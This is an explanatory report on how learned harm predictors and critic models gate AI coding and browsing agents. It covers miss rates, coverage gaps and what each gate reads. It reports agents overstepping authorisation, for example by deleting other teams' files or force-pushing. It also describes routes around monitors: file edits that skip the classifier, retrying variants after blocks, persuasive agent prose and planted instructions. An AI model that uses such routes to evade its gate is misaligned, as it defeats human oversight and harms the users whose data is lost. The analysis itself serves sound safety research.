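# How learned harm predictors fail in runtime AI safety, and which redundancy helps

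## What a harm predictor does and when safety depends on it

An AI agent is a system that acts as well as producing text. It might run commands on a computer, send messages, move money or steer a vehicle. Many agents now work behind a gate, which allows each action, blocks it or escalates it to a person before it takes effect. A growing number of gates base this decision on a harm predictor, a learned model that estimates how dangerous a proposed action is. These gates also have a threshold, which turns the estimate into a decision, and fixed rules, which settle some actions without a prediction.

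Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the gate around the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent may propose a dangerous action. The agent may pursue the user's goal but go further than the user wanted. It may misjudge what an action affects, for instance by treating a shared resource as private. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the agent may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic does not currently see in practice. The remedy in each case is to block the action.

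The older method is to ask the user, and users tire of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary prompt. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the automated gate blocked 89% of them. These are the vendor's figures, and clearly dangerous commands are the easy case, but the results help explain why developers use a model instead.

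### One deletion, from proposal to outcome

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out the old exports from a March test in the company's cloud storage. The agent lists the storage, finds 4,000 files whose names begin with "export", and proposes a command that would delete them all, including some that belong to another team. The command has not run yet.

The gate applies its fixed rules first, and the harm predictor receives only commands that no rule allows or forbids outright. The predictor's input typically includes the user's request, the proposed command and some of what came before. The predictor returns an estimate, say 0.35, which the gate compares with its threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 the gate blocks the deletion, and with a threshold of 0.5 it lets the deletion run. Reading 0.35 as a 35% chance of harm assumes that the predictor is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities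 match observed frequencies. After a block, the agent usually receives a notice and can propose a narrower command, or a person takes over. After an approval, the files are deleted and can be recovered only if there are backups.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a case much like this one. A user asked an agent to remove stale experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the predictor approved. When the researchers added the ownership restriction to the request, the gate blocked the same action.

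The estimate combines two questions, as a formula from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, makes plain. Write s for the present state of the world, a for the action and s′ for a state that might follow. In simplified form:

P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(harm | s′), summed over all s′

The first factor is a forecast of which files will disappear and whether copies will survive. The second is a judgement about whether that outcome counts as harm. A predictor can return the total without computing the two factors separately, but it can get either one wrong. It may wrongly predict that the name pattern matches only test files. Or it may correctly predict that the command will destroy another team's work but wrongly judge that the user agreed to that. Anthropic found the second kind of error in most of the misses it examined. Its classifier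 had correctly identified the force-push or the deletion, then treated a vague remark by the user as consent.

### Safety classifiers, critic models and cost critics

A safety classifier takes in text or an action, usually with some context, and labels it allowed or not allowed, often with a score. The classifier in *StepGuard* (2026) receives the context and the agent's next tool call (such as a request to run a command or send an email) and blocks calls it classifies as unsafe before they run. A manual analysis of its 575 errors on fixed benchmarks found 307 safe cases labelled unsafe, mostly because the classifier gave too much weight to a sensitive-looking tool or a suspicious context. The other 268 errors were unsafe cases labelled safe, and were harder to characterise. No single action in them looked harmful, so the classifier had to connect intent, authorisation and consequences across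 several steps.

A critic model is a language model that judges a proposed action against the user's request and a set of rules. It returns a verdict, often with written reasons. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, the critic model receives the original instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action. It labels the action "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". "Unrelated" covers actions that have nothing to do with the task, whether or not they would cause harm. When the critic model blocks an action, it also returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state.

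The distinction between classifiers and critic models is loose in practice. Anthropic calls its predictor a classifier, but it is a critic model by the definition above, because it is a language model that checks each action against the user's messages and a written list of rules.

Cost critics come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a decision rule, called a policy, by trial and reward. A cost critic takes a state and an action and returns one number, the predicted future safety cost. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a cost of 1 when the simulated robot fails catastrophically and 0 otherwise. Since an episode ends at the first failure, the expected total cost is the probability of failing. The critic is trained to overestimate that probability, so that its errors fall on the cautious side. An action runs if its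 predicted value is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, the policy draws another action, up to 100 times. If none passes, the action with the lowest predicted value runs anyway, so this gate cannot refuse to act. That may be the only sensible choice for a robot already in motion, but it would be strange for a system deciding whether to delete a file.

Other designs use the same kind of number differently. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), the cost critic adds up predicted safety costs over time, with later costs counting for less, and training penalises the policy for actions with a high total. This critic shapes the policy during training rather than checking its actions at runtime. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a runtime filter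 that makes the smallest change to an unsafe action that brings the critic's value to an acceptable level. That suits a steering angle, which can be adjusted by two degrees, but a delete command has fewer intermediate options.

### Miss rate, false-block rate and coverage

Two rates describe the predictor's errors. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions judged by the predictor that it allows. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions judged by the predictor that it blocks. (Statisticians call them the false-negative and false-positive rates.) For action i, let y be 1 if the action is dangerous and b be 1 if the gate blocks it, with both 0 otherwise. Then:

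miss rate = Σ yᵢ(1 − bᵢ) / Σ yᵢ

false-block rate = Σ (1 − yᵢ)bᵢ / Σ (1 − yᵢ)

Yang and colleagues apply these formulas by counting out-of-scope actions as the dangerous ones. An action is out of scope if the user's authorisation does not cover it, whether or not it looks dangerous. On development and operations tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests, Claude Code's gate approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, a miss rate of 54%, and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones, a false-block rate of 37%. The difference between blocking 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones is small enough to be chance.

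Either rate alone can mislead, since a gate that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Something close to this happened when the researchers replayed recorded requests on a stronger model. Misses on the 24 actions fell from 10 to 1, but the stronger model refused all 197 requests that reached its second stage of checking, and the product treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

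Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that reach the harm predictor. Neither error rate measures coverage, because both count only the actions that the predictor judged. An action can bypass the predictor because a fixed rule allows it, or because the agent gets the same result by a route that the gate does not monitor. A gate can therefore stop very few dangerous actions even when its predictor has a very low miss rate.

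### How much harm gets through

Let N be the number of dangerous actions that the agent proposes, c the coverage and m the miss rate. Of the N proposals, N × (1 − c) run without any judgement. The predictor receives the other N × c and lets a share m of them pass. So:

dangerous actions reaching execution = N × [(1 − c) + c × m]

If an agent attempts N = 100 dangerous actions, and the predictor judges a fraction c = 0.9 of them and misses a fraction m = 0.17 of those it judges, about 25 get through. Of these, 10 were never judged and about 15 were misjudged. The coverage figure is only illustrative, but the miss rate is the one Anthropic measured on 52 dangerous actions that its agent had attempted in real sessions.

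| Gate | Never judged | Misjudged | Reach execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.9, m = 0.17 | 10 | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| Miss rate halved | 10 | 7.7 | 17.7 |
| Full coverage, same miss rate | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Perfect predictor, same coverage | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Halving the miss rate helps slightly less here than closing a 10% gap in coverage. The first could take a year of model development, while the second might take only a change to how file operations are routed. Anthropic tried to reduce its consent errors by rewriting the classifier's instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The third row's result holds only if the newly covered actions are as easy to judge as the rest. They may well be harder, since the gate's designers probably exempted them from the predictor because they looked routine.

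The predictor's misses let through more harmful actions than the gaps in coverage do when c × m exceeds 1 − c, or equivalently when m exceeds (1 − c)/c. At 90% coverage, this threshold is a miss rate of about 11%. At 99% it is about 1%, so in a gate that sends nearly everything to the predictor, the predictor is almost always the weaker part. Below 50% coverage, more harmful actions go unjudged than are misjudged, whatever the miss rate.

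*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides measured values for the formula. The study ran Claude Code's gate on 128 operations tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the predictor. Among the dangerous actions that did reach it, the predictor missed 70.3%. The formula gives 0.368 + 0.632 × 0.703, or 81%, which matches the measured end-to-end rate of 81.0%. The close match is partly luck, because the 36.8% includes harmless actions. More dangerous actions got through because the predictor missed them than because they bypassed it, but even with a perfect predictor, more than a third would still have got through. The gap between this 70% and Anthropic's 17% also shows how much m depends on the workload. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and do not consider the two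 figures contradictory.

Even an executed dangerous action may not cause harm. Calculating residual risk, the expected harm that remains after every safeguard has acted, therefore also requires multiplying by f, the share of executed dangerous actions that later safeguards fail to stop, and v, the average severity of those not stopped.

residual risk = N × [(1 − c) + c × m] × f × v

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), on agents that control physical machines, similarly separates how often a malicious instruction gets past the guardrail from how often a hazard follows. The second rate is typically lower.

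Backups can do the same for files. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Rogue Claude AI Tasked with Renumbering Pages Accidentally Deletes Law Professor's Entire Syllabus*, reported that William Baude of the University of Chicago lost his syllabus and a year of lecture notes to an agent but later recovered them through Dropbox. Such a recovery can be counted as a stopped action or as a low-severity harm, but not both. If backups restore the files in four out of five of the wrongly executed deletions in the example, f is 0.2 and about five of the 25 losses are permanent. Halving the miss rate then prevents one or two more permanent losses, compared with nearly eight without backups.

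Severity needs a unit that can be multiplied, such as money or hours of lost work. Anthropic grades incidents from 0, a reversible change on the user's own machine, to 10, irreversible damage to a whole company. This scale is good enough for ranking incidents, but two incidents graded 5 do not obviously add up to the same harm as one graded 10.

The harm from the predictor's misses is N × c × m × f × v. Safety depends heavily on the predictor when dangerous proposals are common, nearly all of them reach it, little behind it would stop them, and the damage is severe. It hardly depends on the predictor when any one of those factors is close to zero. If the agent's account has no permission to delete the other team's files, the predictor can miss that deletion every time without causing harm, because ordinary software enforces this hard limit whatever the predictor returns. N can also shrink.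 When Yang and colleagues added the missing authorisation rules to the users' requests and reran 384 tasks, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

Both f and v have to come from the actions that actually get past the gate. A backup system that rescues 80% of all deletions may rescue far fewer of the ones that the predictor misjudges, if the same files confuse both (error correlation, in the statistical phrase). Much therefore turns on why a miss happened, and there are three distinct causes:

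- The predictor errs at random, as when Yang and colleagues put the same 24 out-of-scope actions to one product's predictor three times and counted 13, 10 and 16 misses.
- The predictor errs where the agent errs, as it may well have done on the 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions in that study that broke rules found in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs.
- Someone steers the predictor into error, and since that someone can be the agent, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its classifier receives.

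Running the same harm predictor a second time has a fair chance of catching a harm it missed at random. It does little when the predictor was never given the relevant rule, and anyone who can manipulate the first prediction can probably manipulate the second.

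## How an action passes through a deployed gate

The gate around a predictor determines whether the predictor receives the relevant rule and who can get text into its input. Three companies have each described a gate in one of their products in enough detail to trace an action through it. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex guard coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. The User Alignment Critic in Google Chrome guards an agent that clicks and types on websites. All three predictors are critic models.

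### Which actions reach the predictor

Anthropic divides Claude Code's actions into three tiers. The first covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, plus any action the user's rules allow. The second covers edits to files inside the project directory. Actions in these two tiers run without a prediction. The third tier covers everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and edits elsewhere on the machine. These actions go to the classifier.

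The exemption for project files relies on version control, software that records each change so that a developer can inspect and undo it. Dangerous edits to these files lower the coverage c in the formula for residual risk, but f should also be low for them. This reasoning fails for files that version control does not track and for edits that do their damage before anyone inspects them.

Users can undo this arrangement with their own rules. To avoid constant prompts, many developers had told Claude Code to allow every command that begins with the name of a programming language, such as "python". Such a command can run any program. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because otherwise the classifier would never receive the commands most able to cause damage. Narrow rules stay in force, but Anthropic's configuration guide warns that they can let through a destructive option that their author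 did not foresee. An optional setting sends every shell command to the classifier, apart from a few catastrophic deletions that the product handles separately. It adds a short wait to each command and is probably the easiest improvement for anyone worried about coverage.

In a newer feature that Anthropic calls Code Mode, the agent writes a program that calls its tools. The classifier reviews the program once, before it starts, and does not review the individual calls as they run, even when a call's target depends on data the program fetched along the way.

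Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that ordinary software enforces. By default the agent can edit files only in chosen directories and cannot reach the network. It works without review inside those limits. To go beyond them it has to ask, and a second agent, the reviewer, decides in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

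So the reviewer judged about 7% of all actions. Its coverage is the share of dangerous actions it judged, which is unknown because the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 9,280 were dangerous. The sandbox limits the damage those actions could do, but an agent can still, without approval, wreck the files it has permission to edit. Broad exemptions are also a problem. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox.

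Chrome's critic checks each action proposed by the main model, the planner. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) also describes restrictions around the critic. A separate component decides which websites are relevant to each task, and the agent can act only on those. The full design also lists sites that the agent may read but not act on, though the first release tracked only sites where it may do both. The user has to confirm before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause", which is a weaker safeguard because a model has to recognise that the agent is about to buy or send something.

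### Two passes through one classifier

Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs only yes or no. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model receives the same input again, but with the final instruction changed to ask for careful reasoning. The second answer is final, so the gate blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

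Anthropic measured the effect in March 2026 on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second consisted of overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Employees had refused these at the time, or someone had flagged them afterwards. The third contained artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders (exfiltration).

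| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Misses rise because the second stage can only release actions. It never examines what the first stage let through. If m₁ is the first stage's miss rate and q is the share of correctly flagged dangerous actions that the second stage releases, then:

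miss rate of the gate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × q

For the overeager actions, 0.17 = 0.066 + 0.934 × q, so q is about 0.11, which means the second stage wrongly released about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first had caught. For the exfiltration attempts, q is about 0.04. But the second stage also correctly released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged.

The second stage adds a safeguard against false blocks, but however well the model reasons there, the gate's miss rate cannot fall below m₁. Preventing false blocks may still be worth the additional misses. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. With an agent that proposes dangerous actions ten times as often, it would let through about ten more while preventing nearly as many false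 blocks, which would not be worthwhile if the damage were severe enough.

The 17% is rough because it comes from only 52 actions, and the table now describes an old version of the classifier. That version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and Anthropic has since made Claude Sonnet 5 the default. Anthropic published newer results in August, including a miss rate of 7%, down from 12%, on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. That test covers deliberate attacks, so it cannot replace the 17%, which concerns an agent with good intentions and poor judgement.

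### Auto-review's published figures

OpenAI reports recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses. Trębacz and colleagues measured a recall of 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions, so the miss rate was 9.7%. These actions covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations.

For planted instructions, the headline recall is 99.3%, but this covers only attacks that ran an outsider's code, stole secrets or uploaded data. Recall fell to 90.2% when the researchers added destructive deletions and tampering with data. They say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that they often agreed. If they are right, part of the gap between the two figures is a disagreement about what counts as an attack worth stopping.

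A third figure, 96.1% on the hard part of the MonitoringBench test, is based on an easier criterion. The reviewer succeeds if it would refuse at least one action in a sequence. In deployment, a refusal at the ninth step does not help if the fourth step has already sent the data out.

OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% don't show that Auto-review misses less, because the test sets aren't comparable. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an agent had reasoned its way to an action that seemed plausible, while OpenAI's cases are synthetic. Anthropic's classifier missed only 5.7% of the company's synthetic cases, although those involved a different kind of harm.

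The false-block figures are similarly uncertain. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. If users were right to approve all of them, the false-block rate is 0.9%. But users approve nearly everything, so some of Auto-review's refusals may have been correct. Parker's account of Chrome gives no error rates for the critic.

In testing, Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and so did automated attackers. They do not expect this kind of system ever to give deterministic guarantees. They also advise against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox.

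The April figures describe an earlier version of Auto-review. OpenAI released a new one shortly before Anthropic published its August comparison of the two products. By October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026), OpenAI required Auto-review for all internal use of Codex and had extended it to block attempts to disable monitoring.

### What the predictor may read

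The three developers disagree most about what to give the predictor as input. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a compact transcript that includes much of what the other two gates withhold from the predictor.

| Input | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Chrome User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the stated goal |
| Agent's own prose | No | Messages shown to the user, but not hidden reasoning | No |
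| Tool outputs or web pages | No | Yes, where relevant | No unfiltered web content |
| Proposed action | The command itself | The exact request | Metadata about the action |
| Additional facts | Project instructions and some checks by the product | Occasional read-only checks by the reviewer | None described |

Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input because it might persuade the classifier. An agent that wants to delete something can write that the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that the files definitely belong to the user, and the classifier may accept the claim. Anthropic also removes tool outputs, because planted instructions enter through them. If a file tells the agent to send a list of passwords to some web address "for validation" and the agent obeys, the classifier never reads the file. It does receive the command that sends the passwords, and nothing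 in the user's request calls for that command. Chrome's critic is protected in the same way, since it receives no raw web content and a malicious page therefore cannot put instructions directly into its input.

Neither product's protection is complete. The agent still writes the command, which can include a comment or a reassuring file name. In Chrome, a planner misled by a malicious page still chooses the action that the metadata describes.

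Withholding text from a gate also withholds facts. In the March exports example, Claude Code's classifier would receive the user's request and the command with its name pattern, but not the list of 4,000 files, so it could not distinguish the test exports from the other team's. It might well block the command anyway, because mass deletion in cloud storage is on its default block list, but not because it had detected the mistake. The Codex reviewer could read the list and spot the mistake if the list named the owners, but it would also read anything an attacker had written into a file name. If the agent worked through the storage company's website in Chrome, the critic could recognize that a deletion fitted the user's goal, but it could identify the selected files only if the metadata showed them.

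Anthropic gives a smaller example of the same loss. A user asks the agent to cancel a job, and the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123". The classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

When Anthropic gave the classifier the agent's prose and the tool outputs, performance on its overeager test cases fell. So even without an attacker, the extra text did more harm than good. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. This is decent evidence for one model on one small set of cases. OpenAI chose the fuller transcript. Its reviewer runs on a different model with different instructions, so the same experiment could come out differently there.

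The later fall from 12% to 7% on Apollo's attacks came mainly from giving the classifier more context, including the state of the project's files and whether a code repository was public. Neither the agent nor an outside web page supplies this context as prose. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, for example, Anthropic has Claude Code itself check whether any such work exists and pass the answer to the classifier. This is consistent with the earlier result if the effect of added text depends on who wrote it rather than how much there is. The practical lesson for someone building a gate is to have ordinary software look up the facts that identify a target, instead of choosing between the agent's account and nothing.

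When the product cannot look up a fact, it can require the agent to state that fact in the command. For example, the default rules block the deletion of a folder identified only by a variable if the classifier cannot find the variable's value. The agent can then propose the deletion again with the full path written out. Sometimes only the user can supply the fact. Claude Code's own requests to the classifier omit the result of a command that checks whether a repository is public, so the user may have to state whether it is, as Anthropic's guide explains.

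Even trusted text can mislead Claude Code's classifier, which reads the project's standing instructions from the same file that the agent loads. A line such as "never force-push" restrains both the agent and the classifier, but a mistake in the file about which servers are safe to change also misleads both. If someone tells the agent not to publish anything yet, the classifier looks for that instruction in the transcript at every check, but the instruction may disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that has to hold.

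A coding agent can delegate part of its work to a subagent, a second copy with its own task. The main agent's instruction then appears where the subagent would normally find the user's message. A classifier that trusts user messages would mistake this instruction for the user's authorisation, and would be influenced by the agent's prose, which Anthropic otherwise removes. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, while the instruction is still recognisable as the agent's choice. AFurther check reviews the subagent's work at the end, in case something it read has misled it, but this check only attaches a warning to the subagent's report and does not withhold it.

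Claude Code and Chrome both use a separate model to read the material that their action checks exclude. In Claude Code, this model scans tool outputs for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. In Chrome, it scans web pages and can stop actions based on a page it classifies as malicious. A planted instruction has to get past the scan and then produce an action that the action check classifies as consistent with the user's request. The action check never receives the instruction, so wording that gets past the scan can't directly mislead it. Claude Code's two classification stages don't have this advantage because they share a model and an input, so a fact missing from one stage is also missing from the other.

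### Misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent, so more facts about files would not have prevented them. In one kind of case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the project's recorded history. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that approval as covering later actions too.

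These errors come from the user's messages, the only prose that Anthropic deliberately kept in the classifier's input. Consistent with this explanation, an experimental version that received only the agent's commands missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version. It received no user messages, so it could not mistake a remark for permission. But it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic did not adopt it.

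Anthropic has since narrowed what a user's words can permit. The rules that Anthropic now documents have four levels of precedence:

- "Hard deny" rules, which cover data exfiltration by default, block an action whatever the user has said.
- "Soft deny" rules block destructive actions unless an exception or the user's explicit intent applies.
- "Allow" rules make exceptions to the soft ones.
- Explicit intent clears a remaining soft block only if the user's message describes the exact action.

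Telling the agent "you can force-push" is no longer enough under these rules. The user has to name the branch that the agent would overwrite.

Under a hard deny rule, the classifier doesn't have to decide whether the user consented to an action, so it should avoid the errors that come with that decision. For other actions, it still has to judge whether a message is specific enough to count as consent, which is easier than guessing what a vague message implied. A "hard deny" rule is a sentence in the classifier's instructions, which the model can misapply, so it is not a hard limit in the sense used here. Claude Code does have hard limits, in a separate list of forbidden actions that ordinary software enforces before the classifier runs.

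OpenAI's reviewer has the same problem. According to OpenAI, it may approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. The model itself judges whether the authorisation is sufficient. Chrome's critic depends on the user's words more than the other two do, because it mainly decides whether an action serves the user's stated goal.

### After a block

None of the three gates ends the task at the first refusal. Claude Code and Codex instruct the agent to find a safer way and not to pursue the same result by a workaround. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals. Most false blocks therefore require one more attempt but no human attention.

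It also gives a persistent agent more chances, so each product sets a limit. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. For Chrome, Parker mentions only that the planner can return control to the user after repeated failures.

Even within these limits, the miss rate per action understates the risk from an agent that tries again. If each variant of a dangerous action has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. In Codex, OpenAI notes, any decision other than a refusal resets the count of consecutive refusals, so an agent that mixes in harmless requests faces only the looser limit. With 20 attempts, Claude Code's limit for a whole session, the chance of at least one success rises to 98%.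 Real variants are not independent, because a classifier that has blocked one will often block the next for the same reason, so the true figures are probably a good deal lower.

A person can overrule either coding gate, within limits. In Codex, the user can approve one refused action for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry, taking the approval into account, and can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

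The limits matter most when nobody is watching, and Claude Code has become more permissive in that case. In March, Anthropic wrote that a run with no user to ask would terminate on reaching the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action in such a run does not execute, but the agent keeps working and can propose more actions until the run ends, unless the developer has set up another way to answer prompts.

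## Stating which actions count as harmful

The same command to delete the March exports is routine if the user owns every matching file and harmful if some of the files belong to another team. A harm predictor can therefore misclassify the command even if its model has made no error, because the correct classification depends on what the user authorised.

Yang and colleagues define authorisation precisely enough to test. Let T(a) be the set of objects that action a would change, such as files or jobs, and let S be the set that the user permits the agent to change. The action is out of scope if T(a) contains anything outside S. Users seldom list S object by object. They describe it by conditions, for example:

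S = {x : environment(x) = dev, owner(x) = alex, component(x) = auth}

To apply this, a predictor needs the conditions and the attributes of each target. If its input leaves out the owner condition, a rule is missing. If the input contains that condition but the command gives only a job number, a fact about the target is missing. If the input contains both and the predictor still approves a harmful action, it has misapplied the rule. A single miss rate combines all three errors, although they need different repairs. Somebody has to write down a missing rule, and ordinary software can often look up a missing fact. A better model or better instructions should mainly help with misapplied rules.

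An out-of-scope action may do no damage. For example, Yang and colleagues' count includes two attempts to restart services that did not exist. Scope is a stand-in for harm, chosen because a benchmark can check whether an action is in scope.

### AmPermBench and the file-edit route

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench, the source of the 81% miss rate in the first section, to make S hard to infer. Its 128 tasks ask an agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests name a single job, and others refer to "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers. A reference answer for each request specifies which objects the agent may change and which it must leave alone. Objects in the two groups often have nearly identical names.

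The 93 actions that bypassed the classifier were edits to project files. When the agent could not find the usual command for a task, it tended to edit the file in which the simulated environment recorded its jobs or stored objects. Of these edits, 51 were out of scope, and all 51 went through. The gate did worst on artefact cleanup, where it missed 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and 49 of those 78 misses were file edits. Ji and colleagues don't consider this evasion, because the agent used the tool that worked.

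The simulation probably inflated the share of such edits considerably. Removing a line from a local file deletes nothing from real cloud storage, so an agent without the storage command would usually have failed. But some projects do define their servers or data pipelines in files, and there an edit that skips the classifier can do real harm. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested a later version of Claude Code, notes that file operations already allowed in the working directory still skip the classifier.

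The gate's other decisions seem to have depended on how alarming an action looked. On production systems it missed 74.7% of out-of-scope actions, compared with 88.1% on development systems, but it also blocked 34.8% of authorised actions, compared with 9.2%. It blocked more of both kinds of action in production and was not much better at telling them apart.

The prompts in Ji and colleagues' appendix make it hard to accept their claim that the labels follow mechanically from the ticket, owner and environment in the user's request. One prompt asks the agent to clean up "my stale artifacts" for tickets numbered 48xx. The reference answer permits three files from a component called auth and protects a file named obj-dev-billing-4812, but the request mentions neither auth nor billing. Another version of the prompt drops the word "my", yet the permitted files stay the same. In three of the four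 task families, the prompt also tells the agent to act directly, if it has enough information, instead of asking a follow-up question.

### The same actions with the rules written down

Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks in November 2026 on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Qwen team. Claude Code's gate had the 54% miss rate and 37% false-block rate given in the first section. The rates were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code. These rates cannot be used to rank the products, because each gate judged only the actions its own agent proposed. Codex's agent proposed 84 out-of-scope actions, while Claude Code's proposed 24.

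Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that the gates had never received. The researchers therefore added a scope statement to each request and resubmitted the recorded actions to the gates without running them. The statement for artefact cleanup permits deleting only artefacts that are in dev, belong to alex and are part of auth. It does not list the files, so the gate still has to check each target against those conditions.

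| Gate | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate is 67% here and 54% above because the columns for the original request come from a repeat of the decisions. Codex has a range because the researchers ran its comparison twice. The paper's abstract describes these as miss rates on the 132 actions with unstated rules, but its table uses all 143 actions as the denominator. Codex's drop in false blocks could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

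Both kinds of error fell together. A stricter threshold could not have done that, since it reduces misses by blocking more of everything.

Without the rules, a stronger checking model did not help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell only because of the refusals described in the first section.

Giving models more context did not reliably reduce misses. The researchers tested nine models on the same actions with the same procedure. Pooled over ten settings, the miss rate was 58% with the default input, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% with each target's current attributes added as well. False blocks fell from 25% to 16%. The additions cut Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate from 80% to 56% but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 36% to 53%.

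The same facts helped once the rules were stated. Stating the rules cut pooled misses to 9%. Adding tool outputs then cut them to 2%, and adding target attributes to 1%. Job cancellations explain much of this. A cancellation command may contain only an identifier, while the owner appears in an earlier listing. Ownership matters only when the task is restricted to the user's own jobs, and the predictor can apply that restriction only if it can identify the owner. With the rules stated but no listing, models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, slightly more than the 55% they missed before. With the listing, they missed 4%.

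Codex also produced clear examples of a misapplied rule. Its reviewer rates the user's authorisation and the action's risk separately. In the second run with rules stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of these 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually mentioning that the change was small or reversible. The reviewer approved these deletions and restarts even though it had correctly judged that the user had not authorised them. An instruction that low risk cannot replace permission might fix this, but more facts would not.

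Across the three products, 26 misses remained, counting Codex's first run. Six came from facts that appeared only in tool outputs, and seven came from approving actions as low-risk or reversible. Three were commands that changed nothing. The cause of the other ten is unknown because Codex's reasoning was not saved.

### Whether a missing rule is the predictor's failure

Suppose that authorised and out-of-scope actions look the same in the predictor's input. The predictor must then block both at the same rate, whatever that rate is, and so:

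miss rate + false-block rate = (1 − block rate) + block rate = 1

A gate that blocks at random also scores 1, and a perfect gate scores 0. In Yang and colleagues' original runs, the sums were 0.91 for Claude Code, 1.03 for Codex and 1.11 for Qwen Code. In Ji and colleagues' earlier study, the sum was 1.02 for the actions that Claude Code's classifier judged. The gates did about as well as chance on these tasks. With the rules stated, the sums fell to between 0.10 and 0.29.

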